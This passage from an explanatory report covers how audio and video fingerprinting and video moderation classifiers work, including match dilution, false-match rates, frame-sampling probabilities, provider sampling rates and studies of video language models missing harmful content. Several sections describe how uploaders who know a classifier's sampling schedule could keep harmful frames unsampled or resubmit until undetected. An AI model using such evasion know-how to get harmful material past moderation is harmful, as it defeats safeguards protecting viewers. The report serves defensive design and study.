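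Most of these tests place the clip at random or in the middle of the track. *Unified Music Identification for Tracks and Versions* (2026) explains that this is because a system should identify a clip wherever it lies in the original. Its test uses a random ten-second segment from each of about 211,000 tracks. For cover versions it uses whole tracks, because a random segment of one version may have no counterpart in another. Ten seconds may therefore be enough to find a copied recording but too little to recognise a new performance of the same song.

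### Several clips in one recording

These tests start with a clip that has already been cut out. A system that checks uploads has to find where the known material begins and ends, and dilution can return depending on the length of audio it uses for each search.

NAFP divides audio into one-second segments that start half a second apart. According to *Enhancing Neural Audio Fingerprint Robustness to Audio Degradation for Music Identification* (2025), it finds candidate tracks for the segments and then averages the similarity over the whole sequence. A ten-second sequence has 19 segments. If only three seconds come from a known song, five segments lie entirely within it. If those five have a similarity of 0.9 and the other 14 have 0.1, the average is 0.31. That could easily fall below a threshold that a two-second sequence taken entirely from the same song would pass with an average of 0.9.

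Short sequences avoid this dilution but are less reliable in noise. In the paper's test, 12.7% of the sequences contained parts of two tracks, so the problem arises even with ordinary music recordings.

*Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models* (2025) describes a method for recordings made of snippets from several tracks. The method looks up each segment separately, keeps up to five candidates for each, and discards those with a similarity below 0.7. It then groups the remaining matches by track and looks for ones that follow a consistent timeline, allowing for a change of speed. The first and last matches on that timeline mark where the snippet starts and ends. Because matches are grouped by track, the method can assess five seconds of one song separately from an hour of others.

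*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) describes an open system called audfprint, which counts the hashes that agree on one time difference, as Wang's method does. It also describes the ISCC Audio-Code, which reduces a whole file to a single code of 64 or 256 bits. This code takes very little storage, but no part of it corresponds to a particular ten seconds of the recording, so it is poorly suited to finding a short clip.

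### Whole-video and segment signatures

Video fingerprints involve the same choice. Many start with PDQ, a method from Meta that shrinks an image to a 64 × 64 grid of brightness values and reduces its broad patterns to 256 bits. Two images match if few of their bits differ. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested two open systems that apply it to video:

- TMK+PDQF combines PDQ features from all the frames into one signature for the whole video, which also keeps some information about timing.
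- vPDQ keeps separate hashes, one per second in this benchmark. The score is the share of the upload's hashes that are within 31 bits of some hash in the reference.

The next table shows how added material affects each kind of score when an upload contains all of a known 60-second video. The first column of results is for a simple whole-video signature that averages the frames' features. These results assume that the added material has nothing in common with the known video. TMK+PDQF's actual scores differ from them because it also uses timing.

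| Length of upload | Similarity of averaged signatures | Share of the upload that matches | Share of the known video that matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 seconds | 0.99 | 90% | 100% |
| 2 minutes | 0.71 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 minutes | 0.11 | 10% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 0.02 | 1.7% | 100% |

A whole-video signature can still match when a short title or advertisement is added, but it fails when the known video is a small part of a compilation. Keeping separate hashes preserves evidence of the match, but vPDQ's score in this benchmark also falls because it is divided by the length of the upload. Dividing by the length of the known video instead solves the problem in this example.

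A match can also be a small share of the known video when the upload uses only part of it. A 30-second excerpt from a two-hour film covers 0.4% of the film, however short the upload is. If the excerpt is in an hour-long compilation, it also covers only 0.8% of the upload. But 30 hashes in a row still match 30 consecutive seconds of the film. A system can find that sequence by checking that the matches all have the same time difference between the upload and the film, as Wang's system does for sound. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that methods combining separate frames with alignment in time did best at finding copied segments in a 2023 competition.

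Checking the order of frames also helps prevent false matches. vPDQ's score checks whether each upload frame has a close reference frame, but not whether the frames occur in the same order. A video with a long black screen or a common title card could match many unrelated videos on a large share of its frames. Alignment reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because ten seconds of an unchanging title card will line up with any other ten seconds of the same card.

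A scene signature is a compromise between the two. The system divides each video where the picture changes abruptly and makes one signature for each scene. A compilation of ten known scenes can produce ten separate matches, and material between the scenes doesn't dilute them. This suits child-safety work, where one known scene of abuse in an otherwise unknown video is enough to require action. But an edit can change the boundaries by joining or dividing scenes, and a signature for a 40-second scene may not match a five-second excerpt if the picture changes much during the scene.

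The main drawback of dividing a recording more finely is the extra storage. A 256-bit code for a whole video takes 32 bytes, whatever the video's length. One 256-bit hash per second takes 230,400 bytes for a two-hour film, or 7,200 times as much. One 256-bit signature for each ten-second scene would take 23,040 bytes. Hashing one frame a second also leaves only one or two hashes for a very short clip. Classifiers of new video have the same problem when they sample frames.

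### Short matches and false claims

Shorter segments also require more comparisons, each of which could produce a false match. Kazempourradi and colleagues say that a service with millions of references needs a false-match rate of at most one in ten million (10⁻⁷) per comparison. The table shows the share of harmless uploads with at least one false match, assuming errors are independent.

| References | Segments in the upload | One false match in 10 million comparisons | One in a billion |
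|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 1 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 60 | 99.8% | 5.8% |

As with text windows, more comparisons mean more chances for a false match, but here the number of comparisons is also multiplied by the size of the database. Even an error rate of one in a billion comparisons would be too high for a service that acted on every match between single segments.

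Requiring several matches in a row sharply reduces false matches. If one comparison in 10,000 gave a false match and the errors were independent, three in a row would occur by chance about once in a trillion. With one-second segments, requiring three matches would also exclude any clip much shorter than three seconds. A minimum match length therefore partly serves to control false positives. Repeated title cards and drum loops make the real benefit smaller than this calculation suggests.

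A longer minimum match length doesn't prevent every false claim. EFF's *The Mistake So Bad* reports that in January 2019, Content ID flagged 30 seconds of a nine-minute recording of a YouTube user testing a microphone. The claim named the music distributor CD Baby, but the sound was the user's own voice. A 20-second minimum would not have prevented this claim. Requiring a match with 10% of the upload would have, but it would also miss 30 seconds of a real song in any video longer than five minutes.

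EFF says that classical musicians' recordings also attract many matches with other people's performances of the same piece. Two performances can resemble each other from beginning to end, so a longer minimum match length would help little. A stricter fingerprint would help more, but it would also miss more altered copies.

Disputes give only a rough idea of how common such errors are. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, users disputed fewer than 0.5% of automated Content ID claims in the second half of 2023. Some users with a good case may not have known they could dispute a claim, or not have bothered. Bechtold and colleagues found claims on 45% of the test videos that should have had none. They blame copyright trolls, who claim works they have no right to, so better matching would not have prevented many of these claims.

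The right minimum length depends on what the platform does after it finds a match. A copyright claim can automatically redirect a video's advertising income, which is a reason to require a long match or to use YouTube's option of sending doubtful matches to a person. A platform looking for known abuse material has more reason to act on a match of two or three seconds, if someone checks it before the platform reports the uploader.

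## How does frame sampling decide what a video classifier sees?

A video is a series of still frames, often 30 a second. At that rate an hour of video has 108,000 frames, and most video classifiers examine only a small selection. They can miss a scene that falls between two of the chosen frames, as can a fingerprinting system that hashes one frame a second. They can also fail to recognise what a frame shows even when the right one is selected, and some harmful videos contain no frame that is harmful on its own.

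### Why and how classifiers sample

Classifying every frame takes a lot of computation and usually adds little, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. *Adversarially Robust Frame Sampling with Bounded Irregularities* (Li and Wang, 2020) reports that running one common image model on a single small frame takes 7.6 billion operations. Running it on every frame of an hour-long video would take about 820 trillion.

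Video language models, which answer written questions about a video, turn each frame into tokens, so their input limit restricts how many frames they can take in. Beyond a certain point, a model can fit more frames only by keeping less detail from each.

| Method | Frames from a one-hour video | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval, such as one frame a second | 3,600 | Events shorter than the interval |
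| Fixed number, such as 32 | 32 | Events shorter than the gap, which grows with the video |
| One frame per scene | Depends on the number of cuts | Brief events inside a long scene |
| Random times | Any number the developer chooses | Events that fall in a large gap by chance |

Sampling by scene gives a two-second scene as many frames as a ten-minute one, so a short harmful scene with a cut on either side always gets a frame. But a 40-minute recording from a fixed camera has no cuts and would get only one frame. A developer can cover both cases by taking a frame from each scene and another whenever ten seconds pass without a frame.

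### The chance of sampling a short segment

Suppose a harmful segment fills a fraction f of a video of length T, and is equally likely to be anywhere in it. If a classifier takes n evenly spaced frames, they are T/n apart. A segment shorter than this gap contains at most one of them, and the chance that it contains one is its length divided by the gap:

fT ÷ (T/n) = nf

A segment at least as long as the gap between sampled frames always contains one of them. Apart from small effects at the start and end of the video, the chance of sampling the segment is therefore min(1, nf).

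If the classifier instead samples each of its n frames at an independent random time, each frame misses the segment with probability 1 − f. All n frames miss it with probability (1 − f)^n, so at least one frame lands in it with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a segment fills 1% of a video and the classifier takes 32 frames, the chance that at least one frame lands in the segment is 32% with evenly spaced frames and 28% with frames taken at random times. Both methods put the same number of frames in the segment on average, but random sampling sometimes puts two or more there, so it misses the segment more often.

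The next table applies the formulas to an hour-long video.

| Length of the harmful segment | 32 even frames | 32 random frames | 960 even frames | 3,600 even frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.4% | 0.4% | 13% | 50% |
| 4 seconds | 3.6% | 3.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 36 seconds | 32% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 minutes | 100% | 66% | 100% | 100% |

With a fixed number of frames, a segment of a given length gets harder to catch as the video gets longer. A classifier that takes 32 evenly spaced frames always samples at least one frame from a ten-second segment of a two-minute video, but only 27% of the time in a 20-minute video and 4% of the time in a two-hour one.

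### Why unpredictable times can be worth having

The figures for even spacing assume that nobody has arranged the video around the sampling schedule. Someone who knows which frames a classifier examines could keep harmful material out of them, and the 32% chance would fall to zero. If the frames were sampled at random times, the chance would still be 28%. Li and Wang cite researchers who demonstrated this weakness in a well-known cloud service. The service examined only the first frame of each second, and the researchers showed that those frames alone determined the labels it gave to a whole video.

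Shifting an evenly spaced sampling schedule by one random amount is a weak defence. The classifier could then sample any moment, but a single random draw would decide the outcome for the whole video, and someone could resubmit the video until they got a favourable draw.

Li and Wang's method divides the video into equal intervals and takes one frame from each. The first frame comes from a random point in its interval. Each later frame comes from the same point in its interval as the previous frame, shifted slightly earlier or later at random. If a shift would cross the edge of the interval, the method reflects it back inside. With ten-second intervals and shifts of up to one second, neighbouring frames are 9 to 11 seconds apart, yet every moment of the video has the same chance of selection.

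They prove that if harmful material keeps recurring, the probability that sampling misses it entirely falls exponentially with its total duration. The method helps much less with a single short segment. When someone knows how the system works, the method keeps that segment's chance of being sampled close to nf but doesn't raise it above nf.

Repeated attempts also limit the benefit. If each upload has a 28% chance of being caught, someone has a 72% chance of escaping detection on the first try but only a 4% chance of escaping every time if they upload the same video ten times. How much the company gains therefore depends on what it does after it catches a video, such as suspending the account or adding the video's fingerprint to its database.

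Sampling frames at irregular times had little effect on accuracy in Li and Wang's test, which used a collection of about 6 million YouTube videos labelled by topic. They point out that topic labels don't depend much on which frames a classifier receives. The test is therefore weak evidence about brief harmful scenes.

### What providers sample

Several large providers publish their sampling rates. The table draws on Google's *Video understanding*, Stream's *Video Moderation*, and AWS's *Multimodal understanding* and *How to decide between Amazon Rekognition image and video API*. Gemini and Nova are general-purpose models that developers could use for moderation, while Rekognition and Stream offer moderation as a service.

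| Model or service | Usual rate | Longer videos |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, default mode | 1 frame a second | Same rate, for up to 3 hours with a limit of 1 million tokens |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1 frame a second | 960 frames in total above 16 minutes |
| Amazon Rekognition, video moderation | 2 frames a second | None given |
| Stream, video moderation | 1 frame a second | Lower rate; no moderation above 5 minutes |

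Google warns that sampling one frame a second may miss details in videos with rapid motion or quick scene changes, and lets developers set a different rate. AWS recommends keeping high-motion videos under 16 minutes for Nova.

The Nova guide contradicts itself about longer videos. Its text gives a constant 960 frames for videos over 16 minutes, but its table lists 2,700 frames for a 45-minute video. Frames from that video would be 2.8 seconds apart according to the text and one second apart according to the table, so the classifier could miss a two-second scene only if the text is right. AWS's *Video understanding*, the guide to the first version of Nova, has a similar problem. It lists 0.14 frames a second for an hour-long video, although 960 frames would be 0.27 a second.

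Stream doesn't check any frames or speech in a video longer than five minutes or larger than 100 MB, so for many uploads this limit matters more than the sampling rate. An application has to hold or split such videos itself. Stream's chat product publishes each video immediately and removes it later if the check finds a problem, unless the developer's application keeps it hidden until the check finishes.

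Stream's system gives the whole video the strictest verdict that any of its frames receives. This avoids dilution, but longer videos are more likely to trigger false alarms, as with the any-window rule for text.

Combining several sampling rates has a similar drawback. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of potentially harmful teen videos on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai, tested a model at four rates from 0.3 to 1 frame a second. Flagging a video when any of the four runs flags it keeps every correct detection, but also every false alarm. The four runs process 2.5 frames a second in total, so a fair comparison would be a single run at that rate.

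### What one frame a second costs

Sampling an hour-long video at one frame per second produces 112.5 times as many frames as taking a fixed 32 frames. The token counts below use Google's figures of 66 tokens per frame at low resolution and 258 at high resolution, and exclude audio. The prices use the $0.001 per image that Rekognition charged when AWS wrote its comparison.

| | 32 frames | One frame a second |
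|---|---|---|
| Gap between frames | 112.5 seconds | 1 second |
| Gemini tokens, low resolution | 2,112 | 237,600 |
| Gemini tokens, high resolution | 8,256 | 928,800 |
| Rekognition image checks | $0.032 | $3.60 |
| Chance of sampling a 36-second segment | 32% | 100% |

Suppose a company checks 10,000 hour-long videos, 100 of which contain a 36-second harmful segment. Sampling 32 evenly spaced frames per video costs $320 and includes a frame from the harmful segment in about 32 of those 100 videos. Sampling one frame a second costs $36,000 and reaches all 100 segments, but sampling one frame every 36 seconds would also reach them all, for $1,000. One frame a second is worth the extra money if the company needs to catch much shorter segments, or wants several frames from each segment in case the classifier misjudges some.

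Halving the sampling rate halved the cost when AWS ran its image checks on 200 videos totaling about 71 hours. Including frame extraction, the checks cost $676.80 at two frames a second and $338.40 at one. AWS reports similar accuracy for its image and video services at two frames a second, but gives no accuracy figure for one. It warns that longer intervals risk missing inappropriate content between frames.

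### Choosing frames by their content

Adaptive sampling tries to get more from the same number of frames by choosing the ones that seem most relevant. In *APS* (2026), a video language model answered questions about long videos better with 16 chosen frames than with 32 evenly spaced ones, on both benchmarks tested. *MarKey* (2026) reports gains of about four percentage points for two models even with 128 frames, so the advantage isn't limited to very small numbers of frames.

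Frame selection saves less processing than the frame counts suggest because the system must first examine many frames. *Wavelet-based Frame Selection by Detecting Semantic Boundary for Long Video Understanding* (2026) describes a method that takes one candidate frame per second and looks for changes in content. Comparing the candidates with the question took 79% of the preparation time. Using fewer candidates for longer videos cut that step from 19.4 seconds to 5.8 with about the same accuracy. But selection methods can choose only from the candidates, so they can still miss a half-second scene that falls between two of them.

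These benchmarks also differ from moderation because their questions, such as "What colour was the car?", indicate which frames to look for. A moderation system has to check for many kinds of harm without knowing whether any are present. A selector that scores every candidate frame for violence, nudity and other harms is already a content classifier, and if it scores a harmful frame too low, that frame never reaches the main model.

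*VideoBrain* (2026) notes that most adaptive methods choose their frames once, before the main model starts to reason. Google's "agentic" mode for Gemini instead lets the model move around the video, read transcripts and load more frames from the parts it selects. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* (2026) lists checking selected periods at a higher frame rate as one use of this mode. Google says the mode uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos and gives about 7% better results.

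A moderation model that chooses which frames to load could skip the harmful ones. If it relies on the transcript to decide where to look, it might never load a silent violent scene. Google recommends the ordinary mode when a developer needs frame-level precision across a whole clip. A company could use that mode to sample the whole video at a fixed rate, then use adaptive sampling to examine suspicious parts more closely.

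A cascade can also make each check faster. *SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) combines a fast probe with a slower model that reasons about uncertain cases, using at most one frame a second. On AI-generated test videos, the slower model alone took about 5 seconds per video and the cascade took 1.8, with the same average accuracy across categories (76.7%). But the cascade wrongly flagged about 20% of safe videos, compared with 12% for the probe alone. Both stages use the same sampled frames, so the slower model can't find a scene that the probe missed because it fell between frames.

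### Harm that the model receives but doesn't recognise

To flag a harmful segment, a classifier must sample it and then recognise the harm. If it samples 32% of harmful segments and recognises the harm in 80% of those, it flags about 26% of them (0.32 × 0.80). Sampling more frames raises the first percentage, and a better model raises the second.

In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated frame sampling from a 2,000-frame video in which a harmful segment filled between 1% and 10% of the frames. They placed the segment at random 10,000 times for each setting and counted how many of 4, 8, 16 or 32 evenly spaced frames fell inside it. With 4 or 8 sampled frames, at most one fell inside the segment. The same was true with 16 frames when the segment filled less than 6% of the video.

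A classifier that takes the strictest verdict across frames can flag a video because of a single harmful frame. By the formula above, 16 frames have a 96% chance of hitting a segment that fills 6% of the video. But a video language model judges all the frames together, so 15 harmless frames could dilute the harmful one, as harmless text dilutes a harmful passage. Cao and colleagues say the risk of missing a segment completely grows exponentially with the video's length. The formula gives a slower change, since doubling the length halves the chance of sampling a short segment.

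They then tested five open models: LLaVA-Video-7B, two versions of LLaVA-NeXT-Video, VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video. They added harmful material to 200 ordinary videos and asked each model directly whether the video contained violence, crime or pornography. The table gives the average share of videos for which the models answered no.

| Where the harmful material appeared | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
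|---|---|---|---|
| In a four-second segment, filling the screen | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| In a small part of every frame | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Across every frame, partly transparent | 93% | 82% | 93% |

Sampling can't explain the second and third rows, because every sampled frame contained harmful material. It doesn't fully explain the first row either. In a two-minute video, a model that takes 16 evenly spaced frames has a 47% chance of missing a four-second segment, and one that takes 32 should always sample it. Yet each model's average omission rate for these segments was between 93% and 100%. Cao and colleagues list LLaVA-Video's usual rate as one frame a second, or about four frames per segment, but its omission rate was still 95%.

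Besides sampling, two other causes may explain why a video model misses harmful content. Models compress each frame to save tokens, for example from a 14 × 14 grid of patches to a 7 × 7 grid, which can blur a small harmful area. The part of the model that writes the answer may also underuse the visual information it receives.

To test the second cause, they compared LLaVA-Video with the image encoder inside it. Both did well on harmless videos, but the encoder's features identified harmful videos much more often than the full model's answers did, so the encoder had captured useful evidence. However, researchers usually train a probe of such features on labelled examples, whereas the full model only received a question, so some of the gap may come from the full model's lack of task-specific training.

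The omission rates are also limited evidence about current moderation systems, because Cao and colleagues tested five general-purpose models from 2024 and used only ten harmful clips per category. In the tests by Nahin and colleagues, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 correctly classified 94% of sexual videos and 84% of violent ones, but only 28% of those showing abuse. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the videos used by Nahin and colleagues were not ordinary footage with a short harmful segment added. Their results do show that recognition can vary greatly between categories even when sampling stays the same.

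### Harm that no single frame shows

A classifier that judges frames separately can examine every frame and still miss harm that depends on their order. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge AI-generated clips with this kind of harm. When people saw only a single frame, they blocked it 5.4% of the time, about as often as frames from harmless control clips (4.6%). Sampling more frames would not help a frame-by-frame classifier here, because no single frame is harmful.

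In *Distributed Implicit Harm*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in videos whose scenes are harmless on their own but together convey something harmful, such as a racist comparison. People judged 96% of the complete videos harmful, but only 2.5% of the separate scenes.

Models that receive the whole sequence do better than chance at this, but not well. Without further guidance, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 18% of these videos, GPT-5.4 11% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 21%. A list of harm categories raised detection to 44% for Gemini and 38% for Claude, while all three models still classified at least 99% of harmless videos correctly. Most of the test videos were synthetic, but Wang and colleagues saw the same weakness in a smaller set from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Training on such examples raised detection by more than 60 percentage points in the strongest models they trained,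 so the weakness isn't inherent in video models.

Sampling still matters for this kind of harm, because the sampled frames must include all the relevant scenes. If a video's meaning depends on two separate scenes that each fill 1% of it, 32 evenly spaced frames have about a 10% chance of including both (0.32 × 0.32), compared with a 32% chance of including a particular one.

A video's sound can contain harmful content that the pictures don't show. Nova 2 Lite ignores the soundtrack. Stream can transcribe speech and classify the text, but a transcript leaves out tone of voice and most other sounds. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026), which describes a moderation model for a large video and live-streaming platform, supports letting the model process sound directly, partly because transcription loses such evidence.

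### Finding the moment, and checking live video

A human reviewer can work much faster if the classifier also gives the time of the harmful segment. This is easy when the classifier scores frames separately, because the system knows when each frame occurs. Rekognition's video service returns a time with each label. The precision depends on the gap between frames. If only one of 32 frames from an hour-long video is flagged, the harmful segment could have started up to 112.5 seconds earlier and ended up to 112.5 seconds later, so the reviewer has to check almost four minutes of video. Sampling one frame a second reduces that to two seconds.

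Video language models may not give reliable times for harmful material even when they detect it. Cao, Song and colleagues asked a model for the start and end times of the harmful material in nine videos it had correctly flagged, and every answer was wrong. The model placed the harm at 59 minutes in one video that lasted less than two minutes. Gemini receives a timestamp for every second of video, which should help, but a developer would still need to test its answers against known times.

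Some sampling methods don't work on live video, because a system can't spread 32 frames evenly over a broadcast of unknown length. It has to sample at intervals as the video arrives. AWS recommends its image service for this, since a developer can capture frames from the stream and check each one immediately. Its video service works on stored files and took an average of 24 seconds to process videos shorter than 90 seconds.

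The interval also determines how long viewers see harmful material before the system can react. With one frame every ten seconds, the first harmful frame reaches the classifier an average of five seconds after the harm starts, and ten seconds at worst. Checking one frame a second reduces the average to half a second, plus processing time. At the Rekognition image price above, a stream that runs all day would cost $86.40 instead of $8.64. A platform could use the slower rate for most streams and switch to the faster one after a suspicious frame or a viewer's report, although viewers would usually still see the first few seconds of harm.
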